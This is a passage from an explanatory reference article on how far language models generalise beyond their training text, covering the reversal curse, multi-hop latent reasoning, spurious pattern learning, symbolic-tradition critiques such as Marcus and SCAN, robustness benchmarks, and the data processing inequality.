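Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for what changes inside the model. They repeated the city and function tasks with Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, and found that fine-tuning often had much the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal calculations. They then left the model's weights unchanged and trained only a steering vector, which they added wherever the code name appeared. This worked at least as well as fine-tuning.

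They hypothesize that Gemma already represents Tokyo internally and uses that representation whenever it answers questions about distances, food or language. Training searches for a vector that produces the correct distances. A vector that makes the model treat the code name like Tokyo does this, and it also lets the model apply everything else it has learned about Tokyo to the code name.

If this is right, the model learns one link between a new name and an old concept, rather than reasoning through thousands of distances. The answer is still new, since no document contained the link. But this mechanism should work best when the model already has a concept for the hidden fact, and poorly when the concept itself is new.

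The explanation is incomplete. The learned vectors barely resembled the obvious candidate, which is the difference between the model's internal numbers for the real name and for the code name, and they varied noticeably between training runs. The effect is also fragile. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned all of Gemma's layers instead of one, it learned to predict distances and outputs but could answer almost no questions about the cities and functions behind them.

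### Facts that work in only one direction

A model can also miss conclusions that look trivial. Its training text might state that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, yet the model may be unable to say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. This failure is called the reversal curse, and *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) notes that it has appeared in models of every size. The term covers only reversals that logically follow from the original statement. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that reversing "A is B" is not always a valid inference. For example, "Tom Cruise is an actor" does not imply that any given actor is Tom Cruise.

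The usual explanation is that a model trained on next-token prediction learns from a sentence in only one direction. A sentence that names Cruise first trains the model to predict his mother's name from his, but never his name from hers. *DiffER* (2026) compares the transformer's memory to a one-way lookup, in which a key retrieves a value but not the reverse. It adds that most research has studied only models that predict the next token, so the reversal curse might be a side effect of that training or a deeper failure to grasp relations.

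More recent experiments suggest that models fail to reverse facts mostly because of how they are trained. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) taught models invented facts. They presented many of these in both directions, so that the models could learn that the relation reverses, but presented the test facts in only one. With ordinary next-token training, accuracy on the reversed questions was near zero. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to reconstruct sentences with some words hidden, and it correctly answered 45 percent of reversed questions about fictional celebrities and 17 percent of those about nonsense words.

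This remedy worked only if training sometimes hid the first name in the sentence and made the model fill it in. Otherwise, accuracy fell to zero. The trained models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse were also far apart, as if they were separate facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models had stored each fact twice, once per direction, instead of learning to reverse facts.

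Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, found a simpler remedy. They kept next-token training and added no reversed sentences, only sentences that carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". A model with 1 billion parameters then went from answering almost no reversed questions correctly to answering as many as 50 percent. Next-token prediction therefore does not make the curse unavoidable, but without special measures, models still almost always fail to reverse facts that the training text gives in only one direction.

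There are exceptions. After learning the outputs of Treutlein and colleagues' functions, GPT-3.5 could work back from an output to the input, perhaps because pretraining had taught it to invert simple functions. Famous facts should also be less affected, because a large corpus is likely to state them in both directions.

### Combining two facts

The family example from the start of this reference requires joining two facts, that Ana is Ben's mother and that Ben is Carla's father. Researchers call each fact in such a chain a hop. They are especially interested in whether a model can join the facts without writing out any steps before its answer.

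*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) describes fine-tuning four models, including GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of invented facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in the city of Showing". For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included a question that combined the two facts, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", and its answer, to teach the models how to join facts. For the other 243 pairs, the models recalled both facts but answered the combined question no better than chance.

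The models succeeded when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt, and also when one of the facts came from pretraining. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often correctly answer who created Kevin's favourite language. This resembles City 50337, because in both cases the model attaches a new name to a concept it had already learned a lot about.

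In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) asked models questions that required combining only facts from pretraining, such as what year the director of *Jaws* was born. They took the facts from Wikidata, a public database, and used a question only if the model could answer a separate question about each fact it required. With reasoning switched off, three leading open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, answered 37 to 64 percent of two-fact questions correctly. None got more than 12 percent right on questions requiring four or more facts.

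The same models did far better when the facts were in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues replaced the real names with invented ones, so that memory could not help, and added 16 decoy chains. All three models combined two facts without error and three facts correctly at least 94 percent of the time. Their accuracy still fell on longer chains, to between 4 and 29 percent with six facts. Models therefore have trouble reasoning silently through long chains in general, but the trouble starts with much shorter chains when the facts come from memory.

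Smaller models can fail at two-hop reasoning even when the prompt contains every fact they need. Allen-Zhu gave base models with up to 8 billion parameters three people's birth years and three statements of the form "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked for Bob's birth year. The best models, 8-billion-parameter transformers, were right about 50 percent of the time, compared with a third for guessing among the three years. Most of that advantage disappeared when about 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. Yet all the models could repeat a birth year stated in the prompt. The models with perfect scores in *ImplicitHop* had much more training, so this skill probably develops late.

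*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why joining facts from memory is so hard. A transformer passes each token through its layers once, from lower to upper. To find the birthplace of Russ's spouse, the lower layers have to identify Hay before the upper layers can look up where Hay was born. Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts and found that its lower layers did identify the person in the middle, but its upper layers failed to look up the second fact. When a model learns "Hay was born in Showing" as a separate fact, its lower layers learn to find the answer and its upper layers only pass it to the output, so the upper layers never learn to find Showing from Hay.

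The small transformer could therefore join two facts only if its training had included other two-hop questions that used the second fact. Balesni and colleagues had tried forcing the second fact into later layers of Llama 3, but that did not help. This fits Zhang and colleagues' account if the later layers must also learn to use the fact starting from an intermediate result. Running the text through the same layers twice solved the problem in their small model, because the second pass could use the lower layers again.

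Training on enough multi-hop questions also works, but the number of examples needed rises steeply with each hop. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models on facts about 500 invented people linked by 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". Three-hop questions took about 10 times as many training examples as two-hop questions, and four-hop questions took about 100 times as many. Each hop multiplies the number of possible combinations of relations by 20, from 400 for two hops to 160,000 for four, and Yao and colleagues attributed most of the increase in training examples to this growth.

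Newer models, however, are better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7 percent of the two-hop questions and 3.9 percent of the three-hop ones, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 and 34 percent. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Google does not let users switch off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround to suppress it, and there is a small chance that some hidden reasoning raised the scores. Models released since then may do better still.

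### What written reasoning changes

Most of these failures shrink or disappear when a model can write out its steps. In Balesni and colleagues' experiment, the models that scored at chance on questions about Russ's spouse usually answered correctly once they could first write that Russ is married to Hay. Writing this down splits the question into two simple lookups and moves the intermediate result from the weights into the text, where models are much better at using facts, as *ImplicitHop* found. Allen-Zhu gives the same explanation for why models that can recall two facts often cannot even compare them without first writing them down.

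Writing out the intermediate answer also gets around the problem that Zhang and colleagues identified. The model runs through all its layers again for each new token, so after writing "Hay" it can use the lower layers, where it stored Hay's birthplace. Some of the benefit comes from the extra computation alone. Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop score rose from 46 to 60 percent when Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, though they contributed no information.

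If a model reaches an answer by writing out intermediate steps, the answer still counts as knowledge in the weights, because the model supplied the facts itself. How much a model knows beyond its documents therefore depends on how long it is allowed to think. But written steps don't always help. If a model cannot get from Mary Lee Pfeiffer to her son, it cannot write his name as a step. It could still guess famous sons and check each one's mother, but only if the question contains a clue about where to start.

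### Who speaks French and who codes in Java

In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model also draws conclusions that don't follow from its training data. Suppose a model learns from fine-tuning that Alice lives in Paris, that Alice speaks French and that Raul lives in Paris. It will probably infer that Raul speaks French, which is reasonable. If it learns that Alice codes in Java instead of that she speaks French, it tends to infer that Raul codes in Java too, although where someone lives has nothing to do with using Java.

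Huang and colleagues invented people and divided them into five groups. Everyone in a group shared one fact, such as a city, and one "implication", such as a language. The training data gave the fact for everyone but the implication for only 20 percent of the people, and the test covered the implication for the rest. One version used real pairings, such as Paris with French. Another shuffled them, so that Parisians might speak Japanese. The other three paired countries with programming languages, professions with colours, and sports with types of music.

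They scored each model by where it ranked the expected answer among all candidate answers. A mean rank of 0 means the expected answer always came first.

| Model | City and language (real) | City and language (shuffled) | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
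| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

The candidates were the five facts and the five implications, so a random ranking would give an average rank of 4.5. A model that had learned only that the answer must be a language, and not which one, would average 2. All five models were nearly perfect on the real pairs, which they had already learned in pretraining. On the accidental pairs, 17 of the 20 results are better than 2, some by a little and half of them by more than a full place. The models had learned most of the accidental patterns, and as few as four complete examples per group were enough. Gemma even learned to predict the wrong languages for the cities, contrary to its pretraining data.

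Huang and colleagues explain this using a one-layer transformer. The model learns something like a table with a row for each person and a column for each possible answer, where a high number links the two. Training on the example fills in the cells for Alice and Paris, Alice and French, and Raul and Paris, but not the cell for Raul and French. Any number in that cell fits the training data, so the result depends on which solution gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, reaches.

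A transformer stores this table as the product of two matrices. Huang and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, gradient descent favours the table with the smallest nuclear norm, a quantity that tends to be low when the rows repeat a few shared patterns. Take a two-by-two table with a 1 in each of the three trained cells and *x* in the blank one. Its nuclear norm is about 2.24 if *x* is 0, and 2, the lowest possible value, if *x* is 1. Gradient descent therefore fills the blank with a 1, which makes Raul's row the same as Alice's. If the model stored the table as a single matrix, gradient descent would minimise the sum of the squared entries instead, so the blank would stay at 0 and the model would assign every language the same probability for Raul.

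The arithmetic is identical if the second column is Java. What matters is that two things occurred together, not why they did. The theory also explains why so few examples are enough. In the one-layer model, the expected answer beats every rival by a margin of at least

min(√(*m*₁/*m*₂), 1),

where *m*₁ is the number of people in a group whose implication the training data give and *m*₂ is the number whose implication they leave out. With the experiment's split of 20 to 80 percent, the margin is at least 0.5, compared with at least 1 for statements in the training data. It stays above zero even if only one person in the group has both facts.

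Ma and colleagues' remedy for the reversal curse relies on the same tendency of gradient descent to favor shared patterns. They prove that, in a one-layer model, learning to reverse facts with the help of sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" is mathematically equivalent to Huang and colleagues' task. This tendency can thus lead a model to reverse a fact correctly, to infer that Raul speaks French, and to infer that Raul codes in Java. Suppressing it to prevent the last inference would risk losing the other two abilities.

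It is debatable whether the Java answer is a hallucination. Raul does not exist, so no fact makes the answer false. And if everyone in the data who lives in a certain country and has a known programming language uses Java, then Java is a sensible guess for the next person who lives there, though four examples justify little confidence in it. The ranks in the table don't show how confident the models were, or whether they would give the answer unprompted in conversation. The experiment does show that a model can apply an accidental pattern to new people as if it were a rule. When those people are real, many of the resulting statements will be false.

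The proofs cover a single layer, mostly with the attention scores held fixed, while real models have dozens of layers. The experiments on the five larger models support the theory's prediction but do not confirm that the same mathematics explains their results. The training data were also unusually consistent, with no exceptions to the pattern in any group. A web corpus contains many people in France who program in Python, and each is evidence against the Java rule. Accidental patterns are more likely to survive where the corpus has only a few examples, as it does for most obscure subjects.

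## What do critics from the symbolic tradition say, and how has it held up?

The distribution claim, that a model is reliable only on inputs that resemble its training data, is older than language models. Since the 1980s, psychologists and philosophers in the symbolic tradition have argued that neural networks generalise by comparing new cases with familiar ones, whereas people can also apply general rules. If they are right, a model could train on trillions of tokens and still fail on a simple problem that doesn't resemble anything in its training data.

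### Rules that apply to anything

In symbolic reasoning, a rule contains a variable and works on whatever value fills it. The rule for the regular English past tense, *past = stem + "ed"*, turns "walk" into "walked" and works just as well on a verb that nobody has heard before. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, suggests "outgorbachev", for what Boris Yeltsin might have done to Mikhail Gorbachev. Similarly, a computer copies a number by copying each bit into the matching place, whether or not that number has come up before. A lookup table is more limited. If it lists Adam as entry 1 and Eve as entry 2, you can't work out entry 5 from them.

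Early neural networks had no explicit variables of this kind. In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to produce English past tenses without giving it the rule, to show that children might not need the rule either. When other psychologists later tested the network on invented verbs, it gave "freezled" as the past tense of "frilg" and "imin" for "smeeb" (Marcus, 1998, *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*).

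### John loves the girl

The tradition's best-known argument was made in 1988 by the philosopher Fodor and the cognitive scientist Pylyshyn. They observed that no native speaker of English understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John", and called this property systematicity. If people learned a language by memorising a phrase book, systematicity would be a strange coincidence, since one can learn any page of a phrase book without the others. It would be expected, however, if sentences have parts and a rule lets any noun phrase fill either position. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that thoughts must have parts too.

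They argued that the representations in neural networks have no such parts. A network's response to an input depends on the strength of its associations, which depends on what occurred together in training. One could train a network to handle both sentences about John, or just as easily only one. Any systematicity it showed would be an accident of its training, while systematicity in people does not look accidental.

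Fodor and Pylyshyn made an exception for vocabulary. Someone can know what "cat" refers to without knowing what a deciduous conifer is, because people have to learn each word's meaning separately, as they do birthdays. The argument is therefore about derivable truths, and it gives no reason to expect any system, symbolic or neural, to work out an arbitrary fact.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied that a network's representations can have parts, provided that each part is a pattern spread over many units. Smolensky, in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gave a method for building them, which a small example can illustrate. Let the list (1, 1, 0) stand for John and (0, 1, 1) for the role of the one who loves. Multiplying every number in the first list by every number in the second gives a grid with the rows 011, 011 and 000. Now let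 (0, 0, 1) stand for the girl and (1, 0, 0) for the role of the one who is loved, which gives a grid with the rows 000, 000 and 100. The sum of the two grids represents "John loves the girl":

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

To find out who does the loving, we multiply each row by (0, 1, 1), number by number, and add up the results within each row. This gives (2, 2, 0), which is John's list doubled. Doing the same with (1, 0, 0) gives (0, 0, 1), the girl's list. "The girl loves John" combines the same four lists in different pairs, so a network that can represent one sentence this way can represent the other.

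Marcus points out that this method only ties values to variables, and that a network needs further machinery to apply rules to them. *Systematicity redux* describes a dilemma. A network that cannot explain systematicity fails as a theory of the mind, and one that explains it by implementing a symbol system is not an alternative to such a system. The second half matters to psychologists who want to do without symbols, but it matters much less for what a language model can know, because a symbol system implemented in a network could still apply its rules to new values.

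### Copying even numbers

After Smolensky showed what a network could represent, Marcus asked what it would learn. Suppose someone sees 1010 become 1010, 0100 become 0100, 1110 become 1110 and 0000 become 0000, and is asked what 1111 becomes. People answer 1111, because they infer the identity function, *f*(*x*) = *x*. But the examples all end in 0, which makes them even when read as binary numbers, and 1111 is odd. A network that Marcus trained on even numbers generally answered 1110.

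In the original experiment, Marcus trained a network to copy ten-digit binary numbers. The network had ten input units, ten output units and a layer of ten "hidden" units between them. It learned the task when he trained it on all 1,024 possible numbers, but when he trained it only on the even ones, it responded to ten 1s with nine 1s and a 0. He varied the number of hidden units and layers, the learning rate and the order of the examples, and it still failed.

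Marcus described the limit using what he called the training space. Each digit position is a feature that can have the value 0 or 1. An input lies inside the training space if each of its feature values occurred in training, even if that exact input did not. An even number left out of the training set is therefore inside the space, and the network may well copy it correctly. Every odd number is outside, because no training example ended in 1.

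The failure follows from backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights. For a connection that leads to an output unit, the change in weight after each example is

Δ*w* = η · δ · *x*,

where *x* is the activity of the unit at the start of the connection, δ measures the error of the output unit at its end, and η is a constant that sets the size of the step. The error δ depends only on that output unit's own answer and target. Since the right answer for the last digit is always 0, its unit learns to give 0 every time, and whatever the other nine units have learned about copying does not carry over. A similar formula governs the connections that leave the input units. The last input is always 0, so *x* is 0, and those weights never move from their random starting values.

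The network's answer is defensible, given that the last digit was never 1 in training, but people make a different inference. Broader training did not help. When Marcus first trained a network to copy all the numbers, including odd ones, and then trained it to reverse the digits using only even numbers, it could not reverse the odd ones. He also noted that a well-known network for learning family relations could not infer that Abel's sibling is Cain from the fact that Cain's sibling is Abel, which looks like an early case of the reversal curse.

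Marcus accepted that some networks can follow rules. If a network receives a number as a quantity through a single unit, instead of as a row of digits, and one connection links that unit to the output, it can learn to copy by setting that connection's weight to 1. It then copies odd numbers correctly too. He regarded such a network as an implementation of a rule, and he thought that to match what people do, networks would need some machinery for variables.

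Others attributed the problem to the particular networks Marcus had used. *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) describes four changes that each allow a network trained on even numbers to copy odd ones almost perfectly. One is a convolution, which applies the same weights at every position, so what the network learns about the first digit also applies to the last. Another converts the digits into a single quantity before training, which the paper concedes "cheats by avoiding the central difficulty". But *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016) proves that a class of learning algorithms cannot extend such rules to new items, and reports that adding more hidden layers alone does not fix this. The two results are compatible because the limit applies to some network designs and not others.

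Marcus's original argument largely doesn't apply to transformers. They use the same weights at every position in a text, as a convolution does, and attention can carry any token from one position to another. Marcus trained a network on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and found that it could not complete "a blicket is a", because the nonsense word "blicket" had its own untrained unit. Transformers break unfamiliar words into familiar tokens, so "blicket" would be a new combination of those tokens and, by Marcus's definition, probably inside the training space.

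In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus later broadened the criticism. He argued that networks of the kind he had tested are good at memorising their training examples and interpolating among them but poor at going beyond them, and that this problem is widespread in deep learning. This is close to the distribution claim. To test it, researchers had to define the boundary of the training data themselves.

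### "Jump twice"

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) used an artificial language called SCAN, whose 13 words form 20,910 commands. A network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions, so "jump left" becomes a left turn and a jump. They trained recurrent networks, the usual design for language before transformers, on some of the commands and tested the networks on others.

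When trained on a random 80 percent of the commands, the best network translated 99.8 percent of the rest correctly. When the networks were trained on commands that took up to 22 actions and tested on longer ones, the best score was 20.8 percent. A third test came closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. The training data included "jump" only on its own, but "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of command. The best network then got 1.2 percent of commands such as "jump twice" right.

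Someone who knows what "jump" and "run twice" mean can understand "jump twice" without further examples, but the networks needed them and improved gradually. When training included 8 different commands combining "jump" with other words, the best network got 38.3 percent of the remaining ones right, and with 32 it got 88.4 percent. Even a network that had nearly mastered a word could make odd mistakes. One carried out "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left", which is hard to imagine of a person who has learned the rule.

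Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, showed that SCAN, a test of rule learning, does not always capture the kind of generalisation its designers intended. They also reversed the task, so that networks had to work out the command from the actions, and found that networks that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on the reversed version.

Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) and largely solved the "jump" test. They used a transformer built from standard components but changed how they trained it. The network trained on a long series of small tasks, and the meanings of the words changed from one task to the next. Each task gave the network a few examples and then tested it on a new combination. Memorising what "jump" meant in one task didn't help with the next,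 so the network had to learn to pick up meanings from each task's examples and combine them.

| SCAN test | Best recurrent network (2017) | Transformer with ordinary training (2023) | Transformer trained on changing tasks (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection of commands | 99.8% | 100% | 99.98% |
| "Jump" in new combinations | 1.2% | 0.73% | 99.78% |
| Longer action sequences | 20.8% | Not reported | 0% |

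A transformer trained in the ordinary way did no better on "jump" than the older networks, so the improvement came from the training, not the transformer's design. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar effect. After training on many tasks, a network could infer rules from examples in its input and apply them to combinations of colours and animals that were not in the examples.

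Lake and Baroni also compared a network of this kind with people. They gave 25 people 14 examples in an invented language and asked them to interpret new phrases. The people's answers matched the rules 80.7 percent of the time, and the network's matched 82.4 percent of the time. Many of the people's mistakes followed simple habits, such as translating each word into exactly one symbol. The network made such mistakes too, because its training had deliberately included them. People are evidently systematic, but less strictly than a computer program, at least in a language that is new to them.

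The last row of the table shows that the network never gave a correct answer when the action sequence was longer than those in its training. It had practised handling new verbs but not longer sequences. Lake and Baroni concluded that their method works when a new task belongs to the same distribution as the training tasks, which is still the distribution claim, now applied to kinds of task.

### School maths with the details changed

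The text of the web is so varied that ordinary pretraining might have a similar effect on a language model. Researchers can check this by changing details that shouldn't matter in problems that models can solve, as Kambhampati's group did when it renamed the blocks in Blocksworld. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), the best-known test of this kind, takes 100 questions from GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems that many models may have seen in training. It uses templates to produce 50 versions of each question with different names and numbers.

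All versions of a question need the same steps, so a model that had learned them should do about equally well on each version. *GSM-Symbolic* instead reported a consistent drop in accuracy across 25 models and presented this as a sign that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Another version added a clause that sounded relevant but was not, such as a remark that some of the apples were small in a problem about counting apples. One such clause cut accuracy by up to 65 percent.

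The evidence that changing names and numbers lowers scores is weaker than it seemed. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and accounted for some questions being harder than others. A model that struggles with one template tends to miss most of its 50 versions, so the 5,000 answers carry much less information than answers to 5,000 separate questions would. On this analysis, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change.

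Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions tended to have larger numbers than the originals. They measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in a question, a sum that grows by 1 for every extra digit. Controlling for this sum removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the drop was also no longer significant under each of four other prompt formats, two in plain language and two that asked for code. These results weaken the original conclusion but do not refute it. With only 100 original questions, a real but modest drop could easily fail to reach significance, and Długosz and colleagues did not retest the irrelevant clauses, which had caused the largest drop.

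The strongest models of 2026 cope with most such changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered each of 100 problems in seven ways, each at several strengths. Changes to format and wording had little effect on the stronger models. They did much worse when a question had no good answer, especially when its premises were impossible and the right response was to say so.

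*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) used harder problems, from a US mathematics competition for school students, and disguised them in 13 ways, including distorted syntax and visual encodings of the text. On average, GPT-5.4 lost 3 percent of its accuracy, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 percent, and Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52 percent. The accuracy of the open models Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1 fell to zero on some of the distortions, though all the models handled changes of vocabulary fairly well. The results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model only recognises the surface of familiar problems. The result for Claude shows that a model can be very capable on ordinary text and still depend heavily on its form. Some of the errors may also have occurred because the models couldn't decode the disguised text, and those errors are weak evidence about mathematical ability.

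Højer treats this kind of sensitivity as evidence that models do not reason. He requires that a harmless rewrite barely change a model's probabilities, and that a valid conclusion get a probability close to 1. That standard is very strict. The people in Lake and Baroni's experiment departed from the rules about a fifth of the time, and few would infer that they were not reasoning. His requirements are better suited to measuring how reliably a system reasons than to deciding whether it does.

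In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) applied the distribution claim to the steps that reasoning models write out. They trained small transformers from scratch to transform short strings of letters, for instance by moving every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and to show their working. The models were almost perfect on problems like those in training, but they failed almost completely on new combinations of the transformations and had trouble with strings of a different length. Zhao and colleagues concluded that written reasoning reproduces patterns from the training data and breaks down outside them.

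The obvious reply, which Lake and Baroni's later work suggests for SCAN, is that training on only a few transformations does little to push a network towards a general method for combining them, whereas training on constantly changing tasks does. Zhao and colleagues found that a little training on the new problems quickly fixed the failures, but they saw this as patching rather than real generalisation. Their experiment is good evidence that writing out steps does not guarantee that a model will generalise, but it cannot show how far a model trained on trillions of varied tokens does so.

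### Variables inside a transformer

Some critics think no test score could answer their objection. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) argues that a trained network holds a record of outcomes, while an algebra holds an operation, and that scaling up the network only extends the record. If a larger model gives the right past tense for more invented verbs, that therefore answers "a question Marcus was not asking". If this is right, researchers have to look inside a model to see what it computes.

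Marcus's own work provided a useful test for this. He and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants strings of syllables with the pattern ABA, such as "ga na ga". Marcus reports that the infants later paid more attention to new syllables that broke the pattern, such as "wo fe fe", than to new syllables that followed it. They seemed to have learned a pattern that did not depend on particular sounds.

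Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on patterns of this kind. The prompt contained a few examples made of arbitrary tokens, and the model had to complete a new one. The researchers traced the answer to three groups of attention heads, the attention calculations that run in parallel in each layer. Heads in the early layers mark each token with its role in the pattern, A or B, based on how it relates to the tokens around it. Heads in the middle layers predict which role comes next. Later heads find the token that currently fills that role and output it. When the researchers copied the activity of these heads from one prompt into another, the model's predictions changed as this account implies.

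These steps amount to a rule over variables, and the model learned them from training on ordinary text. The argument that a trained network can hold only a record of outcomes is therefore mistaken, at least for this model and task. Patterns of three tokens are very simple, though, and the finding does not show that models do all their reasoning this way. The mechanism works on tokens in the prompt, which may partly explain why models combine two facts much more reliably when the prompt states them than when they have to recall them.

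Further evidence comes from tracing a model's answers back to its training text. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) studied two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. It used influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a given document had more or less weight in training. It applied them to 5 million pretraining documents and compared factual questions with simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

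For the factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and they differed from question to question. The documents that most influenced the answers to mathematical questions hardly ever contained the answer. They tended to show how to do that kind of calculation, in a formula or code, and a document that influenced the answer to one slope problem usually influenced the answers to others with different numbers. The sample was a small part of the corpus, so answers to the mathematical questions could have been in documents that Ruis and colleagues did not examine. But the sample could have missed factual answers in the same way, and those turned up much more often.

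The containment claim fits the factual results of this experiment but not the mathematical ones. The distribution claim fits both if "resembles the training data" means that the corpus shows how to solve problems of that kind. That is a much weaker claim than the one most people have in mind, because a corpus that shows how to find one slope would then cover every pair of points, including the infinitely many that no document mentions.

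### Calculators and proof checkers

Many critics in the symbolic tradition want neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbolic parts. Some of these systems build operations on variables into the machine's basic design, as *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* proposes. Others connect a network to a separate program. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for geometry problems, pairs a language model that suggests extra points and lines with a program that deduces what follows from them.

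The symbolic part provides a guarantee that the system will handle new inputs correctly. Within the limits of its memory, a calculator adds two numbers that nobody has added before as reliably as it adds 2 and 2. A language model that has learned to add may be right nearly every time, but its training doesn't ensure that it will add the next pair correctly.

By this definition, a language model that calls a calculator is part of a neurosymbolic system. But the guarantee covers only the arithmetic. The model still has to read the problem, choose the operation and put the right numbers in the right places. If it adds two numbers that it should have multiplied, the answer will be wrong even though the calculator's sum is correct. Długosz and colleagues cite evidence that larger numbers often disrupt a model's reasoning even when a separate program does the arithmetic. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*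 (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 handled changed names and numbers in GSM-Symbolic no better when it could write and run code repeatedly than when it reasoned only in words. The model may have seen the problems in training, and one small model is limited evidence, but the result is what we would expect if arithmetic was not the main source of error.

A proof checker guarantees more, because it examines every step of an argument. If it accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, whatever process produced the proof. But it cannot check whether the formal statement matches what the user meant. A checker can also supply the rewards when a model is trained by reinforcement learning. If the developers then release the model without the checker, the model has learned from a symbolic system but no longer contains one, and any rules it follows are in its weights.

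Success with tools therefore supports the critics' advice more than their diagnosis. It shows that symbolic parts are useful, but not that networks cannot learn rules. The work on Llama 3 indicates that networks can learn them.

### Which criticism survives

The claim that neural networks cannot apply a rule to new values was correct for the networks Marcus tested in 1998 but is wrong for current language models. Models from 2025 and 2026 solve familiar problems with unfamiliar names and numbers, contain at least some mechanisms that act on variables, and have proved theorems that were not in any model's training data. A definition of interpolation broad enough to cover all of this would no longer exclude anything.

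Fodor and Pylyshyn's point about accidents is the part of their argument that holds up best. A rule in a symbolic system covers every value because of how the system works, while a rule in a language model covers as many values as training happened to make it cover, and nobody can tell from the design where it will stop working. Marcus could predict from the equations that his network would fail on every odd number. No comparable theory predicted that disguising competition problems would lower one leading model's accuracy by 3 percent and another's by 52 percent. Users find out where such a rule fails by testing it, or by relying on an answer that turns out to be wrong.

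A model can also use a learned procedure where it does not apply. A calculation that works for any numbers will produce an answer from impossible premises too, unless something stops it, and even the stronger models in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* did badly on questions with such premises. Older symbolic programs had the same weakness, since a rule over variables does not check whether its inputs make sense. A model can become very good at solving problems without learning when to decline to answer.

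## Can a model reach truths that nobody had written down?

Language models have proved theorems that appear in no training document. Yet the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, seems to imply that no program can get more information out of its data than the data already contain. But the inequality depends on a particular way of measuring information.

### The data processing inequality

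Let *X* be some facts about the world, *Y* a training corpus, and *Z* the weights of a model trained on that corpus. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*) measures, in bits, how much reading *Y* reduces a reader's uncertainty about *X* on average. If the world influences the weights only through the corpus, then

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*).

The proof adds up what the corpus and the weights together reveal about *X*, in two different orders:

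*I*(*X*; *Y*) + *I*(*X*; *Z* | *Y*) = *I*(*X*; *Z*) + *I*(*X*; *Y* | *Z*).

The second term is the information about the world that the weights add for a reader who already has the corpus, and it is zero because the weights depend on the world only through the corpus. The last term can't be negative, so the weights contain at most as much information about the world as the corpus does.

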